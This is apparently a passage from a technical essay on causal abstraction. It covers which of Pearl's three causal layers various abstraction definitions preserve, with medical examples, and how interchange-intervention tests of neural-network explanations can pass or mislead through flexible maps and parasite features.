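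But courts and regulators sometimes need to know about individuals. Suppose a patient completes the treatment, does not recover, and sues. A court that asks whether the treatment was more likely than not to blame would find for the patient if it used the low-level model's probability of 64%, and for the manufacturer if it used the high-level model's 0%. No clinical trial could show which figure is right. A regulator that gives extra weight to harming people who would otherwise have recovered also needs the coupling, because the average benefit can be the same whether the treatment harms 50 patients or none.

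The disagreement does not arise in every lawsuit. If a treated patient recovered and the question is whether the drug caused the recovery, the probabilities are 99% and 88%, and every value the data allow is well above one half.

The word "untestable" also covers several situations. As Mr A's case shows, data from trials and records can settle some counterfactual questions and rule out many answers to others. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* discusses experiments that can answer more of these questions, using a method it calls counterfactual randomization. The experimenter changes the value that some of a variable's effects receive, while its other effects still receive the original value. For example, researchers could record which treatment each patient would choose and then assign one at random. They would learn how patients who wanted the drug do without it. They still could not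 observe both $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ for one patient, because recovery can respond to only one treatment at a time.

If a person's background factors stay the same, trying the other treatment later can reveal more. Tian and Pearl consider Mr B, who has survived without the drug that Mr A took and wonders whether to start taking it. His risk of dying from it lies between 0.2% and 3.1%. He belongs to the group of people who avoided the drug and survived, so neither the 0.2% death rate among people who chose the drug nor the 1.6% rate in the trial is the right figure for him. Tian and Pearl point out that a trial on a random sample of his group would measure the risk.

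The same method could expose the error in the high-level model of the two-dose drug. Of every 1,000 patients, 594 do not receive the full treatment and do not recover. If a hospital then gave all of them both doses, 162 would recover according to the low-level model and 144 according to the high-level one. In the example of two drugs with one name, giving $x_2$ to the patients for whom $x_1$ failed would cure all of them.

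A defender of Dawid's view could reply that these are interventional questions in a larger model, with separate variables for the earlier and later outcomes. That is correct, but someone who has only the small model would need its counterfactuals to predict the result. The prediction also assumes that the background stays constant. Tian and Pearl think this assumption is reasonable for a patient's genes and physical condition, but much less so for an economy, where outside shocks keep changing.

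The hardest case is one in which the background does not persist. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* discusses an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone has to play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun. Each gun has one bullet, and he spins the cylinder before firing. Suppose he dies using the six-chamber gun. No lasting fact about him connects that spin to the one he would have made with the other gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two spins as independent, which makes the probability that he would have survived with the seven-chamber gun 6/7.

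*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* turns this idea into a general rule, which it presents as a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome and the outcome is still partly random, the rule treats the outcomes under different settings of those causes as independent. Dawid once suggested a similar assumption. Every counterfactual then has a definite probability. For the lamp, the rule would make P(Y_0 = 0, Y_1 = 1) equal to 1/4, halfway between its values in the disconnected and connected models.

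The rule does not always agree with the low-level SCM. In the two-dose model, U_Y is a fixed trait of each patient, and it explains why the treatment harms some wealthy patients. If U_Y were instead drawn at random separately for each treatment, every patient for whom the treatment failed would have had the usual 10% chance of recovering without it. The treatment would then be to blame for 10% of the failures instead of 64%. The records and trial results would be identical in both cases, so a court would need evidence about how the drug works in the body to tell them apart.

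This uncertainty is about whether the low-level model is true, and it does not affect whether a high-level model agrees with it, because an SCM's functions determine the answer to every counterfactual question. If the low-level model is only a guess about patients, requiring Layer 3 agreement may mean preserving a part of the guess that no data support. That problem does not arise for a system whose functions we know, such as a computer program.

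## Which layer do older definitions of causal abstraction preserve?

Most older definitions of causal abstraction do not mention the three layers, but we can still classify them by what they require two models to agree on. A pair of models may agree on more than a definition requires, so the models in a Layer 2 definition's standard examples may also agree on counterfactuals.

### Exact transformations

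Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave perhaps the earliest definition, the exact transformation, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. They wanted to know when two models of the same system agree about the effects of interventions, for instance a model of a gas's molecules and a model of its temperature and pressure.

Each model comes with a set of allowed interventions, usually those that somebody could carry out. There are two maps. As before, τ takes low-level settings to high-level ones, and a second map, ω, takes allowed low-level interventions to allowed high-level ones. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

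$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big)=P_H^{\,\omega(i)}.$$

If we intervene in the low-level model and apply τ to the outcomes, we must get the same distribution as when we translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the high-level model. Every allowed high-level intervention must also be the translation of at least one low-level intervention.

Finally, ω has to preserve order: if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for the high-level interventions they map to. Rubenstein and colleagues show what can happen without this condition. Suppose $X_1$ is always 1, $X_2$ is random, and the high-level variable $Y_1$ is their sum. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes the sum 1, so ω could map this intervention to $do(Y_1 = 1)$. Setting both variables to 0 would map to $do(Y_1 = 0)$. All the distributions match. But in the low-level model we can set $X_2$ to 0 and then also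 set $X_1$ to 0, while in the high-level model we would have to undo the first intervention before making the second.

The equation has only one intervention on each side, so it constrains Layer 2 at most. The two staircase lamps from the previous section show that counterfactuals can still differ. If τ and ω are identity maps and every intervention is allowed, the lamp with a connected switch and the lamp with a disconnected one are exact transformations of each other, even though moving the switch would always change the first lamp and never the second. Rubenstein and colleagues say they have not discussed counterfactual reasoning and list it as future work.

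For a constructive abstraction function, L2-τ consistency is a special case of this definition. It allows every intervention on whole groups, including the empty intervention, and ω applies τ to the values that the intervention sets. Other choices of allowed interventions can weaken the requirement. The faulty model of the two-dose drug, which predicts 85.3% recovery under full treatment instead of 50%, is an exact transformation if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and withholding both doses. It is no longer one if we also allow do(A = 1, B = 1). If we allow only the empty intervention, the definition requires only Layer 1 agreement.

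A separate ω can also include interventions that Xia and Bareinboim's rule about whole groups leaves out, such as withholding only the first dose.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) expresses the same idea without structural functions. Its basic objects are probabilities and "causal kernels", which describe the effects of interventions. A single map between levels also determines how the kernels translate.

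### Two unrelated models

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformations can hold between unrelated models. In their example, each model has one background setting with probability 1, and the only allowed intervention is the empty one. One model could be about a lamp that is certain to be on, and the other about an election that a certain party is sure to win. If τ maps every state of the lamp to "the party wins", the resulting distribution matches the election model exactly. Mapping every election result to "the lamp is on" likewise reproduces the lamp model, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

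The functions in the two models could be anything for background settings with probability zero. More generally, the fewer interventions we allow and the fewer background settings have positive probability, the less the definition constrains the high-level model.

### Requiring agreement for every background distribution

Beckers and Halpern compare the models' functions without their probabilities. A high-level model is a uniform transformation of a low-level one if, for every distribution $P_L$ over the low-level background variables, there is a distribution $P_H$ over the high-level background variables that makes the transformation exact. The models' functions, as well as τ and ω, stay the same as these distributions change.

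This rules out agreement that depends on a particular choice of probabilities. In the example of two drugs under one name, each drug cures half of all patients, but only because the two kinds of patient are equally common. If every patient has U = 1, the first drug cures everybody and the second cures nobody. Both interventions translate to "treat the patient", so no $P_H$ can match both results, and the merger is therefore exact for the evenly split $P_L$ but not uniform.

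The same trick of putting all the probability on one individual works in general, and it shows why a uniform transformation gives agreement individual by individual:

1. Pick any low-level background setting $\mathbf{u}_L$ and give it probability 1. Each allowed intervention then has one certain low-level outcome, and so one certain high-level outcome after we apply τ.
2. By assumption, some $P_H$ reproduces all of these outcomes. For each intervention, the high-level background settings that give the right outcome have total probability 1.
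3. If there are only countably many interventions, the settings that give the right outcome for all of them at once also have probability 1. At least one such setting must therefore exist.
4. Choose one and call it $\tau_U(\mathbf{u}_L)$. It is the high-level counterpart of the individual $\mathbf{u}_L$.

Writing $M(\mathbf{u}, i)$ for the outcome of intervention i for the individual **u**, we then have

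$$\tau\big(M_L(\mathbf{u}_L,\,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(\mathbf{u}_L),\,\omega(i)\big)$$

for every individual and every allowed intervention. Beckers and Halpern also prove the converse: if a map $\tau_U$ with this property exists, the transformation is uniform.

Agreement for individuals gives agreement on Layer 3 only if the high-level distribution is the one we get by drawing low-level individuals from $P_L$ and using $\tau_U$ to map each to its high-level counterpart. Both models then give the same share of individuals with any given combination of outcomes under any set of allowed interventions.

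A uniform transformation guarantees that such a $P_H$ exists, but a high-level model may come with a different one. Suppose the high-level model's background picks one of four types of lamp: always off, always on, on when the bottom switch is up, or on when it is down. Every lamp in the low-level model with the connected switch has a counterpart among the last two types, so the high-level functions are a uniform transformation of the low-level ones. If those two types have probability 1/2 each, every counterfactual is right. If the always-on and always-off types have probability 1/2 each instead, every interventional probability is still right, but the counterfactuals are those of a disconnected switch.

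Beckers and Halpern seem to be mistaken in saying that neither of their two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other. Since τ sends every lamp state to the same election result, the high-level distribution that makes this result certain works for every $P_L$. Their next definition adds a condition on τ that excludes the example.

### τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction

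A τ-abstraction differs from a uniform transformation in two ways. Both τ and $\tau_U$ must be surjective, so every high-level setting and every high-level individual has a low-level counterpart. This excludes the lamp and the election, because the map never produces a defeat for the party. It also excludes a high-level model with an extra variable that is always 1 in practice but would make everything else behave arbitrarily if it were 0.

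The other change is that τ determines ω. To translate a low-level intervention, we apply τ to every low-level setting compatible with it. If the results are exactly the settings compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no translation.

Without this rule, a freely chosen ω can hide a difference in causal structure. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, each model has two binary variables, which we can think of as lights. In the first model, the second light copies the first. In the second model, the lights are independent. The first model only allows interventions that set the first light, and the second only allows interventions that set both lights to the same value. If τ is the identity and ω translates "turn the first light on" as "turn both lights on", each model is a uniform transformation of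 the other, although only one has a causal link. Under the new rule, an identity map must translate "turn the first light on" as itself, so the models are no longer abstractions of each other.

The modeller can still choose which low-level interventions to allow. A strong abstraction removes this choice by requiring the models to agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation. It also requires every high-level intervention to be the translation of some low-level one.

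Some sensible high-level models fail this test. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass in the low-level model, and by its kinetic and potential energy in the high-level model. Setting only the mass to a positive number leaves both energies free to take any value, so the corresponding high-level intervention is to do nothing. But at a fixed velocity and height, doubling the mass doubles both energies. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if we only allow interventions that set all three low-level variables together, but it isn't a strong τ-abstraction.

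In a second example, a high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 pixel image. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. No low-level intervention corresponds to setting one count and leaving the other completely free, which again rules out a strong abstraction.

Finally, a constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which τ has a separate sub-map for each group of low-level variables, as in Xia and Bareinboim's constructive abstraction functions. This restricts the form of τ but does not require the models to agree on any new kind of query. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from a few technical exceptions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) offers counterexamples in which concepts correspond to directions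 that involve several low-level variables. But setting one such concept while leaving another free is not an ordinary intervention on those variables, so the counterexamples seem to need a broader notion of intervention than the conjecture uses.

Read literally, the definition of strong abstraction also excludes the two-dose drug. The intervention do(A = 1) leaves X free to be 0 or 1, so it translates to no intervention. But requiring everybody to take the first dose would raise the share of patients who complete the treatment from 34% to 50%. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* avoids this problem by defining constructive abstraction only for interventions on whole groups. With that restriction, the drug model with the hidden common cause is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one.

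According to Beckers and Halpern, all three applications that Rubenstein and colleagues give for exact transformations are also constructive abstractions. One of them averages the variables of a linear model. Suppose there are three inputs and two outputs, and each extra unit of any input adds 6 to the total output. Raising the average input by 1 means adding 3 units, which adds 18 to the total output and 9 to the average. Rubenstein and colleagues' formula leaves out the number of inputs and would give 3, but Beckers and Halpern's version is right. The increase is 9 for every individual, whatever the noise, so this transformation preserves counterfactuals even though the definition of an exact transformation requires only Layer 2 consistency.

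### Proposition 1

Xia and Bareinboim connect their own definition to this older one in Proposition 1. For a constructive abstraction function τ, a high-level model $\mathcal{M}_H$ is L3-τ consistent with a low-level model $\mathcal{M}_L$ if and only if there are models $\mathcal{M}'_L$ and $\mathcal{M}'_H$ such that

- $\mathcal{M}'_L$ has the same Layer 3 distributions as $\mathcal{M}_L$,
- $\mathcal{M}'_H$ has the same Layer 3 distributions as $\mathcal{M}_H$, and
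- $\mathcal{M}'_H$ is a constructive τ-abstraction of $\mathcal{M}'_L$.

Because Beckers and Halpern's definition does not include probabilities, the equivalence holds only if we also require $\tau_U$ to map the low-level background distribution to the high-level one. Without this requirement, the four-type lamp model would be a counterexample, because two copies of it with different background distributions have the same functions but may have different Layer 3 distributions.

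The proposition must allow replacements because Layer 3 consistency compares probabilities, while constructive abstraction compares individuals, including those with probability zero. For example, the patient type with probability zero from the discussion of the abstract invariance condition rules out a constructive abstraction until we remove that type from $\mathcal{M}_L$.

The high-level model may also need to be replaced. Suppose both models describe the connected lamp identically, except that the high-level background also includes a coin that affects nothing. The low-level background has four settings, one for each combination of switch positions, and the high-level background has eight. The models agree on every query, but no function can map four settings onto eight, so $\tau_U$ cannot be surjective. Deleting the coin gives a suitable $\mathcal{M}'_H$.

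For models with finitely many values, we can show that such replacements exist whenever the models are L3-τ consistent. We describe each low-level individual by the list of outcomes they would have under every intervention, and discard the lists with probability zero. Consistency ensures that, for each remaining individual, interventions with the same translation have the same high-level outcomes, so we can translate that individual's list into a high-level one. The translated lists have the same probabilities as the lists in the high-level model, so this translation serves as $\tau_U$. Conversely, if the models agree for each individual and the probabilities match, they agree on every query.

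### Interventional consistency and α-abstraction

Eigil Rischel, Fabio Zennaro and colleagues use another definition, α-abstraction, which has one map for the relevant variables and further maps for their values. Its usual test is interventional consistency. We set some groups of low-level variables, find the resulting distribution of other groups, and translate that distribution to the high level. It must match the distribution we get by first translating the values we set and then intervening in the high-level model.

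This is a Layer 2 condition, since each comparison involves one intervention. Zennaro remarks that agreement between distributions does not imply agreement for individuals. The two lamps, for example, pass the test in both directions.

### Category-theoretic versions

Two recent papers restate these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. A causal model becomes a functor, a rule that assigns a set of values to each variable in a diagram and a process to each mechanism. An abstraction becomes a natural transformation, a family of maps from one such model to another that always gives the same result whether we translate before or after running a process. Which layer an abstraction preserves depends on which processes we include in the diagrams.

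In October 2025, Englberger and Dhami defined causal abstraction using the mechanisms of causal Bayesian networks, which give each variable's probabilities for every setting of its causes. They state a theorem that, for groupings of variables and values like Xia and Bareinboim's, this definition is equivalent to agreement on all interventional distributions. The definition cannot guarantee agreement beyond Layer 2, because these probabilities do not distinguish the two lamps. To get Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction, Englberger and Dhami replace the probabilities with deterministic functions and add the background as an extra variable.

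They also define an "effect-focused" abstraction, in which the maps run from high-level values back to random low-level ones. This lets us merge values with different effects, as long as their proportions within the merged group do not depend on what caused them. In the earlier example, total cholesterol meets this condition, even though no L2-τ consistent model can represent it. Among people with a total of 1, half have high LDL and half have high HDL, whichever diet they follow. The high-level model's 50% risk of heart disease is correct if do(TC = 1) means choosing between these two combinations by a coin toss.

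*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (February 2026) reports that Englberger and Dhami's main definition needs a correction. The corrected version is stricter than constructive abstraction because it also requires each high-level mechanism to match an arrangement of low-level mechanisms.

The 2026 paper focuses on queries rather than mechanisms and distinguishes abstractions by the direction in which they translate queries. A downward abstraction translates a general high-level query, such as "set the treatment", into a low-level one, "set both doses". An upward abstraction translates a specific low-level intervention, such as do(A = 1, B = 0), into a high-level one, do(X = 0). Exact transformations are upward abstractions for a chosen set of interventions. Englberger and Dhami had left open whether exact transformations fit into their own framework.

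For constructive abstraction, the same equation can preserve different layers. If the background factors are inputs to the model and all mechanisms are deterministic, the equation requires agreement for every individual. If the model averages over the background factors internally, the equation compares only interventional distributions.

The paper recovers Layer 3 by using counterfactual queries as processes. Each query copies a single background setting, so all the outcomes it returns belong to the same individual. Requiring agreement on all such queries gives a counterfactual abstraction, while requiring it only on a chosen set gives Xia and Bareinboim's Q-τ consistency.

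The table lists what each definition guarantees. "Matched backgrounds" means that $\tau_U$ turns the low-level background distribution into the high-level one.

| Definition | What has to agree | Layer preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Distributions under each allowed intervention | Layer 2, for allowed interventions only |
| Uniform transformation | Outcomes for each low-level individual under each allowed intervention | Layer 3 for allowed interventions, with matched backgrounds |
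| τ-abstraction | The same, with ω fixed by τ and no unused high-level settings or individuals | Layer 3 for allowed interventions, with matched backgrounds |
| Strong abstraction | The same, for every intervention that translates | Layer 3, with matched backgrounds |
| Constructive abstraction | The same, with a separate sub-map for each group | Layer 3, with matched backgrounds |
| α-abstraction with interventional consistency | Distributions under interventions on whole groups | Layer 2 |
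| Englberger and Dhami's main definition, for probabilistic models | Probabilities produced by each mechanism | Layer 2 |
| Effect-focused abstraction | The same, with low-level values drawn at random | Layer 2, only if interventions on merged values are also random |
| Counterfactual abstraction | Joint outcomes under several interventions | Layer 3 |
| Q-τ consistency | One chosen query | Only that query |

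## Which layer do tests of neural-network explanations check?

We know every function in the low-level model of a neural network. The model's variables are activations, the numbers that the network's units ("neurons") compute, and each is a fixed function of earlier ones. We can run the network on an input, then change some activations and run it again on the same input, but we can't rerun a patient under the same conditions with a different treatment.

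Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use causal abstraction to try to work out which algorithms neural networks implement. They propose a simple algorithm as the high-level model, map groups of activations to its variables, and check whether the network and the algorithm respond to interventions in the same way.

### Swapping activations between inputs

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the source and record one group of activations. Then we run it on the base with that group set to the recorded values. We do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

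The latest version of *Causal Abstraction*, from 2025, works through a test of this kind. The input is a row of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The right answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y_1 for whether the first pair matches and Y_2 for whether the second pair does. It outputs True if Y_1 and Y_2 are equal.

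The paper sets the network's weights by hand. Each shape is a pair of numbers. Four neurons in the first layer compute the differences between the first two shapes, and four more do the same for the last two. The four neurons in each group are all zero exactly when the two shapes they compare match, so the first group corresponds to Y_1 and the second to Y_2.

Take (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) as the base and (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) as the source. To test Y_2:

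1. Run the network on the source and record the second group. All four activations are 0, because the last two shapes match.
2. Run the network on the base. Two neurons in the second group would now be 1.494 and 0.123, because a triangle and a square differ. Set all four to 0 instead.
3. Let the network compute the rest. Its answer changes from False to True.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, with Y_2 set to its value on the source, True. Y_1 is already True, so this answer also changes from False to True.

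(Read literally, the paper's rule for interpreting the two output neurons reverses every answer, which seems to be a slip.)

There are 81 possible inputs, so testing each variable on its own takes 6,561 runs, one for each pair of base and source inputs. Testing both variables together, with a separate source for each, takes another 531,441 runs. The paper reports that the network and the algorithm agree in every run.

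The map from activations to the algorithm's values also comes from running inputs. Four zeros in the second group mean "Y_2 is True" because Y_2 is True on the inputs that produce them. If two inputs produced the same activations but different values of Y_2, the abstraction would fail. The map assigns no value to activations that no input produces, and the test does not cover them.

Few trained networks pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is the proportion of inputs on which the two give the same answer.

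### Matching runs and matching distributions

An interchange test compares two outputs for the same base input. This is stricter than comparing how often each output occurs.

Suppose a network receives two bits, s and u, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A hidden activation H copies s, and the network outputs H ⊕ u. A proposed algorithm also sets H to s but outputs u regardless of H. The only variables are H and the output Y, and s and u are background factors.

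On Layer 1, every combination of H and Y has probability 1/4 in both models. On Layer 2, Y is 1 half the time whether we set H to 0 or to 1, and setting Y has no effect on H. The models therefore agree exactly on both layers, like the connected and disconnected lamps. Comparing them one input at a time gives a different result:

| u | H set to | Network's output | Algorithm's output | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
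| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

An interchange test with random inputs sets H at random, because H takes the source's value of s. The outputs then match in half the cases, so the accuracy is 50%.

We could have found the error in this example without intervening, because the two outputs differ on every input with s = 1. That would not work if the network instead output H ⊕ s ⊕ u, using s a second time. In a normal run H equals s, so the two cancel and the output is u, as in the algorithm. Layers 1 and 2 still agree for H and Y. But if the source has a different s from the base, the network's output flips and the algorithm's does not, so interchange accuracy is again 50%.

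Each input here corresponds to an individual, so if H and the output match for every input and every setting of H, the models also agree on Layer 3.

### Is the input a variable?

Authors describe interchange interventions differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists them under Layer 2 and reserves Layer 3 for questions about a specific run, such as whether a behaviour would still have occurred without a certain internal feature. *PLOT* (2026) calls the result of an interchange intervention a "base-specific counterfactual outcome".

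Both descriptions can be right, because the layer depends on how we model the input. If the input is part of the background, then comparing what one input would produce under several settings of H is a Layer 3 question. But we can also treat the input as a variable and set it. *Causal Abstraction* does this, and notes that other authors call such variables exogenous. The same comparison then consists of several Layer 2 queries, such as the output under do(s = 1, u = 0, H = 1). For that query the network gives 1 and the algorithm gives 0, so they disagree on Layer 2.

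When every input is a variable that we can set, a deterministic network has no randomness left. Complete agreement on Layer 2 then guarantees agreement on Layer 3, because only one coupling is possible. (If a language model picks its next word at random, the random draw has to count as an input as well.)

The layers differ again if we leave out an input. Suppose we keep s as a variable but drop u. In both models, the output is then 1 with probability 1/2 however we set s and H, so we cannot distinguish the models at Layer 2.

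Averaging over merged inputs can have the same effect. If we merge u = 0 and u = 1 into one value, we can still detect the problem using the definition of L2-τ consistency, because the two merged interventions give different outputs. But a researcher who averages over the merged inputs, for instance by reporting only the mean effect of an activation on a class of prompts, gets 50% from both models.

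A third way to lose information is to test too few inputs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two binary inputs whose output depends only on the first. If we test only (0, 0) and (1, 1), an algorithm that computes the output from the second input instead passes the test for a valid abstraction, even though it gives the wrong output on (1, 0).

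One commenter replied that explanations may hold only on a narrow range of inputs and should then state the condition, which here is that the two inputs are equal. The post's author answered that stating the condition would make the predictions correct, but the explanation would still name the wrong cause. Both points seem right. Interventions on the intermediate variable cannot separate the effects of two inputs that always change together, so the test supports the algorithm's predictions on those inputs but does not show which input matters.

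### What the accuracy score leaves out

Accuracy on new examples can be a poor guide to interchange accuracy. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audited 50 small networks on an image task in which one digit indicates which other digit matters. The networks pass information through a few binary variables, which made it possible to run every permitted intervention instead of a sample. Accuracy on held-out images like those used in training could not show what a network had learned to detect. The intended algorithm, which uses the shapes of the digits, mispredicted the outcomes of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

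*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy uses only the algorithm's final output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. A score can therefore be perfect even if an intervention gives some other intermediate variable the wrong value, as long as the error does not reach the output. L2-τ consistency would require that variable to match too.

An average score also doesn't show where the failures are. A score of 90% could mean that the algorithm is exactly right for most kinds of input and useless for one kind, or that it fails occasionally on all kinds. Only in the first case could we keep the algorithm and state where it applies. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for subsets of inputs within which every interchange works. *PLOT* notes that a high score supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish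 a constructive abstraction.

### Maps that are too flexible

So far, each variable in the algorithm has had its own group of neurons. In trained networks, a concept is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use distributed alignment search, which learns new coordinates for a layer's activations and swaps some of those coordinates instead of whole neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama does arithmetic, keeps the network fixed and trains the coordinates so that swaps produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible.

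This training makes the test easier to pass, and the more flexible the map, the easier it gets. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that solves the task. Besides this, they assume that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
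- no layer loses information about the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

This is roughly because a layer's activations identify the input, so a flexible map can compute any variable in the algorithm from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map has to turn the new coordinates back into activations. Activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts always exist, so the map can produce them. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, and the network need not compute any of it.

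Agreement on any layer depends on the map, so comparing outputs more strictly does not solve this problem. The theorem already concerns agreement on every individual input.

The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues compared maps that select individual neurons, linear maps (which only rotate or reflect the activations), and nonlinear maps made from a reversible neural network. On the task of comparing pairs, a small network with random, untrained weights reached over 80% interchange accuracy with the most complex map. In the trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps. The linear results alone might suggest that the algorithm's variables are easier to find in the earlier layers.

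They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, the model should continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

| Pythia models | Can they do the task? | Interchange accuracy with a nonlinear map |
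|---|---|---|
| All sizes, untrained | No | 100% |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | No | Lower than before training |
| 160 and 410 million parameters, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |

The largest of these models began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify concluding from this that the model stores this information linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting.

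One of their results suggests a better test, which is to try the learned map on examples that differ from its training data. When the training and test sentences used different names, the map failed on the test sentences. A map that had captured the network's own variable for word order should not depend on which names appear. Testing on held-out examples that resemble the training data is not enough, since the maps in the main experiments did generalise to held-out data.

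Allowing only linear maps would avoid the theorem, but it might also exclude real features. *Causal Abstraction* considers the restriction too strong and cites recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the issue to an old philosophical worry that almost any physical system implements any computation if the mapping is loose enough. They think the best way to study which maps to allow is to ask how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

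*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking hypotheses from linguistic theory, such as rules of pronunciation or sentence structure. This would leave fewer algorithms to test, but the theorem would still apply, because an unrestricted map can fit a linguist's algorithm to a network as easily as any other algorithm.

### Linear maps can mislead too

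In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even a rotation can create a causal link that the network does not use. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, with no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model writes.

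Now let g be the value of this neuron and n the model's coordinate for number, with n = −0.5 for singular subjects. Suppose the model writes "are" whenever n is positive. Rotating by 45° gives two new coordinates, proportional to g + n and g − n. If we swap only the first, number becomes

$$n_{\text{new}}=\frac{n_{\text{base}}+n_{\text{source}}+g_{\text{source}}-g_{\text{base}}}{2}.$$

With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, this is (−0.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the model writes "are". The swap has carried information from a useless neuron into a direction that affects the output, so the subject's gender falsely appears to control the verb.

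With these numbers, one check still reveals that the algorithm "write 'are' after feminine subjects" is false. If the base and the source are both "the woman", the swap changes nothing and the model correctly writes "is", but the algorithm predicts "are". The algorithm is right for the other three gender combinations, so its accuracy is 75%. This check cannot detect a false algorithm that already predicts the network's normal outputs.

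*Parasite Features* reports such false links in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A related dispute began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can work through directions that are normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not in itself a problem. The examples in *Parasite Features* are harder to dismiss because the direction that changes the output is one the model normally uses, and the false link joins two unrelated concepts.
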